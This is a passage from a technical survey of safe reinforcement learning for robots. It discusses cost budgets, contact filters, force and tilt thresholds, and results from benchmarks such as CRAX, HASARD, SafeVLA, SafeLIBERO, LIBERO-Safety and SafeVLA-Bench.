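A stricter option is to limit the expected cost in every state. With an indicator cost and a limit of 0.025, the policy's next action may have at most a 2.5% chance of being unsafe in any state. This rules out a deliberate shortcut through a hazard, however short. But every state must then have a safe action, and a robot that starts inside a hazard or stands in the path of a moving obstacle may not have one. In that case, no policy satisfies the constraint.

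PPOSauté, one of the algorithms in CRAX, aims to keep almost every episode within the budget by giving the policy the remaining budget as an input. Its results were very sensitive to the discount factor applied to that remaining budget. In Point Goal, a factor of 0.95 gave a reward of 36.9 but a cost of 99.8, so the budget had practically no effect. A factor of 0.999 cut the cost to 0.2, but the policy made practically no progress on the task, with a reward of −0.6.

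### Measuring the longest run of unsafe steps

The statistics so far ignore whether unsafe steps come one after another. Eckel and colleagues argue that a long stay in a danger zone is more harmful than several brief ones. They propose a measure of safety during training called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), which they calculate as follows:

1. Find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and divide it by the length of the episode.
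2. Take the highest of these values in each rollout, which is the batch of episodes that the algorithm collects before an update.
3. Average the results over all the rollouts in one third of training, or only over the worst 10% of them.

Circle2D is a simple simulation in which a dot tries to get close to the centre of a circular forbidden zone. Each step in the zone adds 1 to the cost. The dot starts on the right, and the best permitted position is in a corridor on the left, so the dot has to go around the zone. Harder versions add other gaps in the edge, where the dot may settle too early.

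In the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate over training, 0.11 per step. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so Eckel's group concludes that CPO explored more safely. But CPO's finished policy had an average cost of 8.28, above the budget of 5, while WCSAC's averaged 0.01. A low EMCC during training therefore doesn't mean that the robot will be safe afterwards.

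TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest late EMCC on three of the four versions because it had learned to take the shortest route straight through the zone. The crossing took about 9 of the 50 steps, for an EMCC of about 0.18, but its cost of 9 was nearly twice the budget. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

A less obvious problem is that rollout sizes differ. In these experiments, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20 episodes per rollout, while the other three algorithms collected one. The highest value among ten episodes is usually higher than the value of a single episode. Suppose robot A's 25 unsafe steps are consecutive. With one episode per rollout, robots A and B both have an EMCC of 0.025, averaged over all rollouts. With ten, robot A's EMCC is still 0.025, but robot B's is about 0.22 because roughly 22% of its rollouts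 include a bad episode. The comparison therefore favours algorithms that update after every episode.

This may explain part of a surprising result on Safety-Gymnasium's circle task, where SAC-Lagrangian collected one episode per rollout and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20. SAC-Lagrangian had twice the cost rate (0.33 against 0.17) but a much lower EMCC in the last third of training (0.21 against 0.58).

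The duration of a collision is also a poor guide to its severity, since a long rub can be harmless and a brief touch can break a vase. EMCC is better suited to hazards where harm builds up with exposure, such as heat.

### Budgets of zero

A budget of zero, which might seem natural for serious harm, causes a problem for the Lagrangian method. The method lowers the penalty for cost only when the average cost is below the budget. Cost can't be negative, so every accident during training raises the penalty permanently. The robot may then learn to do nothing.

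*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tests constraints of this kind in six tasks built with the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees the scene in first person. In one task, it collects items from platforms surrounded by lava. The normal version uses what the paper calls soft constraints, which give the agent a cost budget. With hard constraints, the budget is zero, and a violation either ends the episode or destroys most of the agent's progress. The table shows the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian at the easiest level.

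| Task | What incurs a cost | Reward, soft constraint | Reward, hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Carrying too much weight | 7.51 | 0.01 |
| Volcanic Venture | Standing on lava | 42.40 | 1.15 |
| Remedy Rush | Picking up harmful items | 36.37 | 0.01 |
| Collateral Damage | Killing neutral characters | 29.09 | 0.15 |
| Precipice Plunge | Injury from falling | 147.24 | 194.40 |
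| Detonator's Dilemma | Killing neutral characters or injuring itself | 21.49 | 0.03 |

In five of the six tasks, the agent became so cautious that it earned almost no reward. The exception was Precipice Plunge, where it learned to climb down a cave step by step and earned more reward than under the soft constraint. Its average cost there was 0.65, compared with 10 for unconstrained PPO, which suggests that a few episodes still ended in a fall.

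Besides setting the budget to zero, the hard version ends each episode at the first violation, so the agent gets less experience of the rest of the task and, in some tasks, forfeits its rewards. The low rewards therefore can't be attributed to the zero budget alone. They do suggest that forbidding all violations from the start of training is unlikely to produce a useful robot with these methods.

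The soft budgets have the opposite weakness. HASARD set them by experiment so that the tasks would be difficult but leave some room for error. It describes PPOPID, a Lagrangian method with a steadier penalty, as consistently meeting the constraints, yet PPOPID still killed about five neutral characters per one-minute episode in Collateral Damage. This is only a game, but it shows that an agent can stay within budget and still do frequent harm when the budget is based on difficulty.

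### Stricter and looser budgets

Tomilin and colleagues also tested PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The algorithm adapted to each budget, and reward fell as the budget became stricter. It fell considerably more between 25 and 15 than between 35 and 25. HASARD also tested PPO-Lagrangian at a higher and a lower budget and found lower rewards under stricter limits, although in some tasks reward changed out of proportion to the budget.

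The main CRAX results for Point Goal show why a single budget can be misleading:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Verdict at a budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | Unsafe |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | Unsafe |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | Safe |
| PPOCost | 27.1 | 10.2 | Safe |

The costs of FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian differ by 0.2, far too little to matter in practice. PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward, had less than half of PPO-Lagrangian's cost, but both are simply classed as within the budget. PPO-Lagrangian ranks as the best safe algorithm on this task because it earned the highest reward of the algorithms within the budget.

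The table also gives a rough idea of how much reward is lost when cost is reduced. PPO-Lagrangian had a quarter of PPO's cost and only 6% less reward. PPOCost's cost was 15 points lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, but its reward was 21% lower. These are different algorithms, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it agrees with the finding that tightening the budget below 25 greatly reduces reward.

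### Changing the budget during training

A designer who wants a very low final budget can start with a loose one and tighten it as the robot learns. The HASARD researchers suggest shrinking the budget to zero in this way but leave it to future work. The simplest schedule is a straight line from a starting budget to a final one over K stages of training:

$$d_k=d_{\text{start}}+\frac{k}{K}\,\big(d_{\text{end}}-d_{\text{start}}\big)$$

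The closest experiment in CRAX used an abrupt version of this idea. At the hardest level, CRAX trained a policy with no constraint for the first half of training, then switched to a constrained algorithm with the usual budget of 25. This helped in Walker Pathway, where policies trained with the constraint throughout had been too cautious to use much of their budget, but it didn't help in Point Goal. In Reacher Reach, every constrained algorithm tested except FOCOPS ended above the budget, probably because the unsafe habits from the first half were hard to unlearn.

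The evidence is better for keeping the budget fixed and making the task harder in stages. In HASARD's Remedy Rush, PPOPID reached a reward of 18.82 after training on all three levels in order, compared with 6.65 after the same amount of training on the hardest level alone. Its cost was also higher, at 4.90 compared with 3.89. In CRAX, the same approach helped in some tasks but not in Point Goal.

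A loose starting budget also means more accidents during training. If the budget falls linearly from 100 to 0 and the robot always uses all of it, the average training episode contains 50 unsafe steps, twice as many as under a constant budget of 25. This hardly matters in simulation, but on a physical robot those steps could be real collisions.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep the budget constant and instead give the robot a reason to stay below it. They object that existing penalty methods react only after the robot has broken the limit. With x for the estimated cost above the budget (negative when the robot is below it), their penalty is:

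$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

In this formula, α sets the largest bonus for being safe. With α = 1, a robot that is 1 unit below the budget gets a bonus of 0.63, and one that is 5 units below gets 0.99. The bonus levels off so that the robot has little to gain from abandoning its task to reduce cost further. In tests on simulated robots with speed limits, Hazra and colleagues report a better balance of safety and reward than earlier methods achieved. The method could give some protection against small overshoots, but someone still has to choose the budget.

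### From tolerable harm to a budget

A more defensible budget would start from the amount of harm the robot's owner can tolerate, such as one broken object per 1,000 errands for the household robot. None of the benchmarks in this section starts from such a limit.

The designer then has to translate harm into cost. Suppose tests show that 2% of unwanted contacts break something and that an average contact lasts 4 control steps. With h for the tolerable number of breakages per errand, p for the probability that a contact breaks something and ℓ for the average length of a contact, the budget in collision steps is:

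$$d=\frac{h}{p}\,\ell=\frac{0.001}{0.02}\times 4=0.2$$

A budget of 25 in the same kitchen would allow about six contacts per errand and 125 broken objects per 1,000 errands. The benchmarks do not include this calculation either. It requires data on how often contacts cause damage, and a designer would have to repeat it whenever the robot becomes faster or the objects more fragile.

The next step is to choose the statistic that the budget limits. In this example, a single contact costs 4, or 20 times the average budget of 0.2, so about one errand in 20 may include a contact. A chance constraint of 5% expresses this more directly, and about 60 errands in a row without contact would support it at 95% confidence. For harm that builds up over an episode, such as exposure to heat, the average together with the worst 5% of episodes would be more informative. If one violation could injure a person,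 the target should be zero, and the robot probably needs a separate safeguard that can stop it. Most of the benchmarks use the average because it is the usual choice. Eckel's group reports the worst half of episodes, but with the inherited budget of 25.

Finally, the designer should train the robot at several budgets above and below the calculated one, with several seeds each, and publish the curve of task success against cost. An owner with more fragile belongings could then choose a stricter budget. CRAX and HASARD test three budgets, but only with PPO-Lagrangian. They compare the other algorithms only at the default budgets, so FOCOPS and PPOPID might rank differently under stricter ones.

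## Separating wanted from unwanted contact in manipulation

Most contacts are mistakes when a robot drives through a building, but a robot arm has to touch things to grasp, push and place them, so a raw contact count is misleading for manipulation. An arm that carries a mug to a plate gets a higher count than one that misses the mug, and the count rises further if the arm moves slowly. Researchers therefore filter the contact log before counting, which they can do by which two bodies touch, the role of the object, the phase of the task, or the effect of the contact.

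### One episode through four filters

In this invented episode, an arm successfully moves a mug from a crowded part of a table onto a plate. The rows list every contact that involves the arm or the mug in its grip, and the last four columns show how many collision steps each filter counts.

| Contact | Steps | Result | Body pair | Object | Phase | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm brushes a milk carton | 8 | Carton moves 2 mm | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
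| Fingertips press on the table during the grasp | 5 | None | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fingers hold the mug | 100 | Mug travels to the plate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Held mug hits a wine glass | 2 | Glass falls over | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Held mug touches the plate | 10 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fingers knock the mug after letting go | 1 | Mug moves 5 mm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 126 | | 8 | 15 | 16 | 2 |

The body-pair filter uses only the names of the two bodies that the physics engine reports. This version ignores the fingers and counts contact between any other part of the arm and anything else.

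The object filter allows contact between the arm and the mug, which is the target, and between the mug and the plate. Everything else, including the table, is a *bystander*. The filter treats the held mug as part of the arm. If it checked only the arm's surfaces, it would miss the mug's contact with the wine glass and count 13 steps instead of 15.

The phase filter adds a time limit to each permission. The fingers may touch the mug only between grasp and release, so the later knock counts as a collision. The effect filter counts a contact only if it moves a bystander more than 1 centimetre, the displacement limit in RoboPRO.

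The body-pair and effect filters each count one collision event, but the body-pair filter counts the harmless brush against the carton, while the effect filter counts the glass falling over.

### What each filter misses

All four filters permit the grasp, so none of the four totals would change if the fingers cracked the mug. Detecting a crushing grip requires a limit on grip force, which has to be different for a mug and an egg.

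A body-pair filter requires no information about the task, so it is easy to apply to a new one. But it misses contact between the fingers and a bystander, as well as collisions of the held object.

An object filter needs a new list of bystander objects for every instruction. If the arm picked up a sugar bowl instead of the mug, the filter would count every step of that grasp as a collision, even though nothing had broken. It would also miss a chain reaction in which the falling glass knocked the carton off the table, because neither the arm nor the mug would be touching the carton.

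A phase filter needs a definition of when each phase begins. If the grasp phase begins when the fingers first touch the object, the filter treats an accidental knock before the grasp as the start of the grasp and doesn't count it as unwanted contact. A fixed timetable avoids this problem but fails when the arm has to try again. SafeManip's rule that a grasp must stay stable until release is one way to tie a check to a phase without a timetable.

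An effect filter can detect chain reactions if it tracks the position of every bystander object, whether or not the arm touched it. It misses hard impacts on objects that don't move, such as a wall or a heavy oven, and it misses a glass that cracks without moving. It also penalises useful movement, such as pushing the carton aside to reach the mug.

### SafeVLA: five costs in one total

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, combined several kinds of filter in a benchmark called Safety-CHORES. It runs in AI2-THOR, an indoor simulator, with 150,000 computer-generated homes and a library of 800,000 3D objects. A wheeled robot with an arm has to find an object, pick up an object in front of it, or fetch one from elsewhere in the home. Five situations incur a cost:

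| Cost | What incurs it | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | Colliding in a confined space | 1 per step |
| Dangerous equipment | Interacting with a hazard such as a hot stove or exposed wiring | 1 per step |
| Blind spot | Colliding with something the robot saw earlier but no longer sees | 1 per incident |
| Fragile collection | Damaging fragile items close to the one it is handling | 1 per incident |
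| Critical point | Making a precariously placed object fall, even indirectly | 1 per incident |

The dangerous equipment cost filters contacts by the object involved, while the fragile collection and critical point costs filter them by effect. The corner and blind-spot costs depend on where the robot is and what it has seen. For corners, the software compares the numbers of reachable and unreachable map points around the robot, and records a violation if few are reachable and the robot has collided.

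The total counts every step of a collision but counts an event only once, so pushing into a corner for 20 steps adds 20, while knocking a knife off a counter adds 1. Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave all violations the same weight because severity depends on the setting. They note that broken glassware in a laboratory is worse than a dropped cup at home.

Under these definitions, bumping into a clearly visible sofa in an open room might incur no cost. In practice, the definitions seem to miss little unsafe behaviour. The researchers asked GPT-4 to look for other unsafe behaviour in recorded runs, and it proposed rules about walls, doors, falling objects, electrical appliances and pointless movement. The five original costs covered 95 to 100% of the violations of each new rule. This check covers only problems that GPT-4 could identify in the recorded runs.

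Training started from SPOC, a vision-language-action policy trained to imitate expert runs. An earlier method, FLaRe, improves SPOC with reinforcement learning on task reward alone. Zhang's group instead summed the five costs and used the Lagrangian method. Their policy update gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the multiplier. With λ = 3, for example, cost has three quarters of the weight.

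The cost limit was 20% of FLaRe's cost at the end of its training. For the object-finding task, this was 20% of 11.6, or about 2.3 per episode. A percentage was chosen to avoid an arbitrary absolute number, but it makes the limit looser when the baseline's cost is higher. A limit of 10% lowered cost further and may have slightly reduced success. Training took 15 million steps for finding and picking up, and 25 million for fetching. In the finding task, the average cost fell below the limit after about 1 million steps, and success kept improving afterwards, but more slowly.

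The results below give success in per cent and the average total cost per episode.

| Policy | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 43.0 | 13.5 | 86.0 | 10.3 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2 | 12.4 | 91.2 | 7.1 | 60.5 | 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed cost penalty | 75.0 | 4.8 | 91.8 | 7.5 | 45.0 | 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5 | 1.9 | 92.8 | 0.4 | 63.7 | 8.1 |

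SafeVLA had the lowest cost and the highest success in all three tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that it reduced cost by an average of 83.58% relative to FLaRe. That figure matches the reduction in the three tasks' total cost, so the fetch task dominates it. The average of the three separate reductions is 87%.

A breakdown by type shows where the savings came from:

| Cost | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
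| Corner | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| Fragile collection | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Total | 12.010 | 1.770 |

Corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's cost. The other three types, which are closer to actual damage, came to 0.49 per episode. With a single limit of about 2.3, a robot could have met the limit by bumping into fewer walls while breaking just as many fragile things. But the fragile-collection and critical-point costs also fell, by 90% and 75%. The researchers describe the improvement as consistent across all five types. This is true compared with SPOC, but the dangerous-equipment cost was three times FLaRe's. Both values are so low that the difference may be chance.

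The training scenes mattered as well as the costs. When the researchers trained the robot in single rooms without the hazardous arrangements, its cost on the finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate dropped to 64.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that SafeVLA's safety is largely independent of task success. With FLaRe, episodes with higher costs failed more often, and the correlation between cost and success was −0.39. SafeVLA's correlation was −0.18, which they treat as no correlation because the p-value of 0.014 is above their 1% cut-off. It is below the more usual 5% cut-off, so some connection probably remains. Better evidence comes from tasks that the robots could not complete, where SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2, compared with 14.6 for SPOC and 71.7 for FLaRe.

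### SafeLIBERO: avoiding a designated obstacle

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler object filter. It adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tabletop tasks from LIBERO, either near the target (Level I) or in the arm's path (Level II). The resulting benchmark, SafeLIBERO, has 32 scenarios with 50 episodes each.

Its *collision avoidance rate* is the percentage of "strictly collision-free episodes", and a collision doesn't end the episode. The definition leaves open whether a touch is enough or the obstacle has to move, and whether the held object counts as part of the arm. In the mug episode, the second question could decide whether hitting the wine glass counts as a collision.

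Hu and colleagues used the benchmark to test AEGIS, a safety layer that corrects a policy's commands without retraining it. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way.
2. An object detector and depth cameras locate this obstacle, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper.
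3. At every step, the layer looks for the smallest change to the policy's command that keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

With u for the corrected command, u_VLA for the policy's command and h for the gap between the ellipsoids, the third step is:

$$\min_u \|u-u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h \ge -10\,h$$

Here ḣ is the rate at which the gap changes. If the gap is 5 centimetres, it may shrink by at most 50 centimetres per second. At 1 centimetre, the limit is 10 centimetres per second, and at zero the gap may not shrink at all. The gripper can still approach an obstacle, but only more and more slowly.

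The table compares π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, with and without the layer.

| Commands | Collision avoidance without AEGIS (%) | With AEGIS (%) | Success without AEGIS (%) | With AEGIS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement without rotation | 18.7 | 77.9 | 50.9 | 68.1 |
| Movement and rotation | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |

Success rose because the unprotected arm often knocked over obstacles, which then hid or blocked the target. The exception was the group of longer tasks with rotation, where success fell from 54.3 to 46.3% even though collision avoidance rose from 16.5 to 59.8%. Hu's group observed that the layer can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training, such as unusually high ones, and that the policy doesn't recover from them.

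The layer is mathematically guaranteed to prevent collisions only between the gripper and the chosen obstacle, and only if both ellipsoids are correct. The remaining collisions occurred when the vision-language model picked the wrong object, when the software underestimated the obstacle's size, or when another part of the arm hit something. The gripper's ellipsoid also has a fixed size, so it doesn't grow when the gripper picks up a wide bowl.

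### Costs estimated by a learned model

Hand-written filters work well in simulation, where the software tracks which bodies touch. A physical robot may have only camera images. Two methods from 2026 therefore use learned models to estimate the cost.

In *ShieldVLA*, a vision-language model gives each camera image several risk scores between 0 and 1. For navigation, it scores closeness to an obstacle (weight 5), movement towards it (4), contact (5), how much of the obstacle is hidden (2) and lack of room to manoeuvre (3). The arm task uses two other scores, for closeness and overlap. A navigation image that scores 0.8 for closeness, 0.5 for movement, 0.4 for lack of room and zero otherwise has a weighted total of 7.2 out of 19, whereas a binary collision signal would treat it the same as an image of an empty room.

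The researchers then convert the total into a safety margin, which is positive for safe images and negative for unsafe ones. They calibrate the margin with one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. This saves a lot of labelling, but every harmless image from an unsafe episode also gets the label "unsafe".

A second network, the safety critic, learns to predict the worst margin the robot will reach from its current position. Training optimizes only the task reward where the critic predicts safety, and only safety elsewhere. To test the graded costs, the researchers replaced the margin with a binary signal, +1 for safe and −5 for a collision, and kept the rest of the method. An episode counts as a success only if it has no violations.

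| Task | Success: binary | Success: graded | Cost: binary | Cost: graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with a small wheeled robot | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES, navigation | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetch | 0.60 | 0.49 | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Reaching past a cylinder with an arm | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 3.50 |

*ShieldVLA* concludes that the binary signal "collapses task performance on three of four environments", but the drop is large in only two of them. In Safety-CHORES navigation, the difference of 0.03 is no larger than the typical variation between training runs. In the two tasks with a large drop, the binary signal also led to less than half the cost, so the graded version's higher success came with more violations. *ShieldVLA* explains that the binary critic becomes cautious too early because it gets no information about how close a collision is.

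Fetching is the only one of the four tasks in which the robot has to pick something up, and the binary signal led to more safe successes in that task than graded costs did. The comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that graded costs make it easier to distinguish wanted from unwanted contact.

*SafeDojo* (2026) predicts contact with obstacles. The researchers adapted a video model to show what the camera would see if the arm carried out the next eight commands. A small network uses the video model's internal state and the same commands to estimate the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. For each group of SafeLIBERO tasks, the researchers trained these models on 1,500 simulated runs, half of them with collisions. The policy then practised only in the predicted video, so its mistakes could not damage anything.

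The cost of a predicted run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the Lagrangian method tries to keep the average cost at or below 0.2. Brief contacts therefore add little to the cost. If the network is certain of a one-step touch and predicts no other risk, the cost is 1/16, or about 0.06. The two steps in which the mug knocked over the wine glass would have a cost of 0.125, still below the limit. A 16-step scrape and a 100-step scrape would both have a cost of 1, because only 16 steps are counted.

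In tests on new data, the network gave a contact step a higher probability than a contact-free step in 91 to 97% of comparisons. The finished policy had an average predicted cost of 0.10, half the limit, but it still touched an obstacle in 27% of the Level I test episodes. *SafeDojo* cautions that meeting the limit on predicted cost doesn't establish that the robot meets the original constraint in use. The network learned from yes-or-no collision labels, so it can't distinguish a light touch from a hard one.

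The researchers compared several methods on the same policy, OpenVLA-OFT, after training it on collision-free demonstrations. Their published rates for Level I can be converted into the four outcomes, in per cent of all episodes:

| Method | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT alone | 39.0 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 23.0 |
| With AEGIS | 28.5 | 3.9 | 53.0 | 14.6 |
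| With SafeVLA's training | 45.0 | 9.3 | 26.3 | 19.5 |
| With SafeDojo's training | 53.3 | 11.3 | 19.5 | 16.0 |

AEGIS had the highest collision avoidance rate, 81.5%, but the fewest safe successes. In one task, moving two objects, it avoided collisions in every episode but never completed the task. In Hu's tests, AEGIS had increased success. The results may differ because OpenVLA-OFT alone already avoided collisions in 64% of episodes here, so AEGIS had fewer collisions to prevent but could still push the arm into unfamiliar positions.

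On Level II, SafeDojo and SafeVLA were practically tied, with safe success rates of 49.6% and 49.5%. But in 50 trials with physical arms, SafeDojo completed 70% safely, compared with 36% for SafeVLA. SafeDojo's results depend heavily on the initial value of the multiplier. In one simulated task, its safe success rate was 58% with an initial value of 0.2 and 26% with an initial value of 0.6.

### Making safety part of success

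*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ends an episode at the first safety violation and counts the episode as a failure. Of its 75 tasks, 60 test physical safety, such as grasping an object by the right part, working with a person, and avoiding clutter or a hand that holds something. The remaining 15 test whether a model refuses dangerous instructions.

The researchers also supply 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for 40 of the tasks. For each task, a person specifies a few key positions of the gripper relative to the target, and a motion planner computes a path through them. This takes 1.8 minutes of human work per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for steering the arm by hand. The planner must keep the arm and any object it holds clear of all obstacles, which would have prevented the mug from hitting the wine glass. It produced 500 candidates per task, or 20,000 in total, and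 human reviewers removed 336.

Even after training on these demonstrations, the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in only 35 to 89% of episodes, depending on the type and difficulty of the task. Most of the failures had causes other than collisions. On the easiest clutter tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 58.0% of episodes and collided in 2.7%, so about 39% failed without a collision. Cui and colleagues found that policies often hesitated, swung back and forth until time ran out, got the arm into a position where it could hardly move, or grasped the wrong object.

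The merged score can also hide a change in safety. When the researchers rearranged the objects in the clutter tasks, success fell only from 58.0 to 56.3%, but the collision rate more than doubled, from 2.7 to 6.3%. In the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, training on 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50 raised success from 48.9 to 51.3% and lowered the collision rate from 12.7 to 10.0%. The drop in collision rate is small, equal to about four of the roughly 150 episodes behind each result.

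A merged score denies credit for unsafe shortcuts, which can lower the reported success rate substantially. On the fetch task, Zhang's group reports a 63.7% success rate for SafeVLA, while *ShieldVLA*, which counts only safe successes, reports 34%. SafeVLA's average cost is similar in both papers (8.1 or 9.0 in two of Zhang's tables and 9.0 in *ShieldVLA*), so its behaviour was probably similar too. If so, almost half of its successful fetches included a violation.

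Cui and colleagues report a collision rate alongside success, which restores some of the information lost in a merged score. But ending the episode at the first violation makes it impossible to know whether the robot would have finished the task or what else it would have hit. If any contact with a bystander object counted as a violation, the mug episode would have ended when the forearm brushed the milk carton, and the benchmark would not have recorded the falling glass.

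## Setting thresholds for force, displacement and tilt

Force, displacement and tilt vary continuously, so someone has to decide where a violation begins. In the mug episode, the effect filter counted the fallen wine glass but not the milk carton, because the carton moved only 2 millimetres and the limit was 1 centimetre. Lowering the limit to 1 millimetre would have raised the count from 2 collision steps to 10.

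### From a signal to a violation

The safety margin from ForesightSafety-VLA, the limit minus the measured signal, also works for a whole episode. With s(t) for the signal and τ for its upper limit, the episode's margin is the smallest value reached:

$$\rho=\min_{t}\,\big(\tau-s(t)\big)$$

With a limit of 200 newtons, a peak force of 180 newtons gives a margin of 20 newtons. A peak of 201 newtons gives a margin of −1 newton, which counts as a violation.

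Designers can take a limit from a safety standard, the robot's data sheet, an earlier benchmark or the behaviour of the policies they are testing. The last option is circular. Suppose researchers record the peak force in every test episode and set the limit so that 95% of the episodes fall below it. If every robot pressed twice as hard, the limit would double and 5% of the episodes would still violate it. Adding one rough policy would raise the limit and make the others look safer. The speed limit in Safety-Gymnasium has a mild form of this problem, since it is half of a trained robot's top speed.

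Fan and colleagues rule out such limits in SafeVLA-Bench and fix every threshold before they evaluate a policy. They also show how hard it can be to find an outside source for a limit. As an exercise, they added a ninth constraint on the twisting load that a contact puts on the robot. This took about 35 lines of working code and data, and rescoring 600 stored episodes took 1.3 seconds. But the only limit at hand was the maximum torque of a single joint, which doesn't apply to a load on a whole body part, so they left the constraint out of the score.

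### The eight constraints of SafeVLA-Bench

SafeVLA-Bench scores recorded episodes from LIBERO and RoboCasa365 without changing the tasks or retraining the policies. It has eight families of constraints:

| Constraint | Limit | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Force between arm or gripper and furniture | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work near people |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | Same |
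| Force of any recorded contact | 200 N | Same |
| Movement of a bystander object | 5 mm | Boundary between touching and pushing |
| Tilt of the held object during transport | 15° | Cautious sign of a spill |
| Downward slip of the held object | 2 cm | Sign of a failing grasp |
| Joint torque | 87 N·m | Data sheet of the Franka Panda arm, joints 1–4 |
| Contact of the arm with itself | None allowed | Shape of the robot |

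Only the torque limit comes directly from a measured property of the equipment. The 5-millimetre and 15-degree limits are reasonable judgements, but Fan's group doesn't derive them from tests with objects or liquids.

Each constraint applies only to tasks where it makes sense. Tasks have tags, such as "held target" or "non-spillable", and each constraint lists the tags it requires and the tags that switch it off. Putting a wine bottle in a rack requires tilting it, so the tilt constraint is off for that task. It is also off for empty bowls and sealed cartons. An average of 4.4 to 5.2 constraints are active per task, depending on the test suite. If a task combines two actions, a tag from one action can switch off a constraint for the whole episode, which avoids false alarms but can miss violations.

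The tags don't fully separate wanted from unwanted contact. When the robot opens a drawer, the constraint on force against furniture is off because the robot has to pull the handle. The constraint on any contact stays on and covers the gripper's contact with the handle, so a pull of more than 200 newtons is a violation even though the contact is wanted.

Two constraints, joint torque and slip, never recorded a violation. Joint torque stayed below the limit of 87 newton-metres in all the tests, but that limit is far above the 12 newton-metres for which the wrist joints are rated. The slip constraint was available only on LIBERO. As printed, its formula records a violation only if the held object sinks 2 centimetres below a baseline height from before the lift. An object that slid most of the way back to the table would pass, which may explain why no slip violations were recorded.

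### What the limits found

Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies on the four standard LIBERO suites, with 200 episodes per policy and suite. They tested nine policies on 18 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, with 50 episodes per task.

Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, but 18 to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. The gap between success and safety was widest on the LIBERO-Goal suite, where the 18 policies on average succeeded in 94.7% of episodes but avoided violations in only 68.3%. A higher success rate didn't always go with fewer violations. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded more often than the older OpenVLA-7B (94.2% against 69.4%) but also had violations in more of its episodes (28.0% against 22.6%).

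On RoboCasa365, 38 to 56% of successful episodes violated a constraint. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of the nine policies, 81.9%, but ranked sixth for safety, with violations in about half of its episodes. Among the five policies tested on the same starting conditions, including Xiaomi-Robotics-1, success ranged from 43.1 to 81.9%, while the share of safe episodes ranged only from 48.9 to 52.0%.

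The constraints that policies violated most often differed between suites. In LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot moves a bowl to a plate, bystander movement accounted for 76 to 100% of the violations in successful episodes. In RoboCasa365, force and tilt accounted for most of them. A single safety rate therefore doesn't distinguish a policy that nudges its surroundings from one that presses too hard.

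Some tasks were unsafe for every policy. For each task, Fan's group took the policy with the lowest share of unsafe successes. Even that policy had some unsafe successes on 26 of the 58 tasks that at least three policies could complete. On four tasks, more than half of its successes were unsafe:

| Task | Unsafe share of successes, best policy |
|---|---|
| Moving an object from a drawer to the counter (RoboCasa365) | 100% |
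| Turning a knob (LIBERO-Goal) | 89.5% |
| Moving an object from the counter to a cabinet (RoboCasa365) | 76.7% |
| Switching on a microwave (RoboCasa365) | 57.1% |

In the drawer task, every successful run by every policy included a violation. This may mean that the task can't be done within the limits, that all the policies learned the same rough behavior, or that the limit doesn't suit the task. Pressing a real microwave button takes only a few newtons, so a force above 200 newtons in that task would suggest rough policies or unrealistic simulated forces. Fan and colleagues leave open whether to change the rules for these tasks.

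### Scoring severity as well as frequency

The Violation Severity Index measures how far a signal went past its limit. Each constraint has a second value, called the severe anchor, at which the score reaches its maximum. With s for the anchor, the depth of a violation is:

$$d=\min\left(1,\;\frac{\max(0,-\rho)}{|s-\tau|}\right)$$

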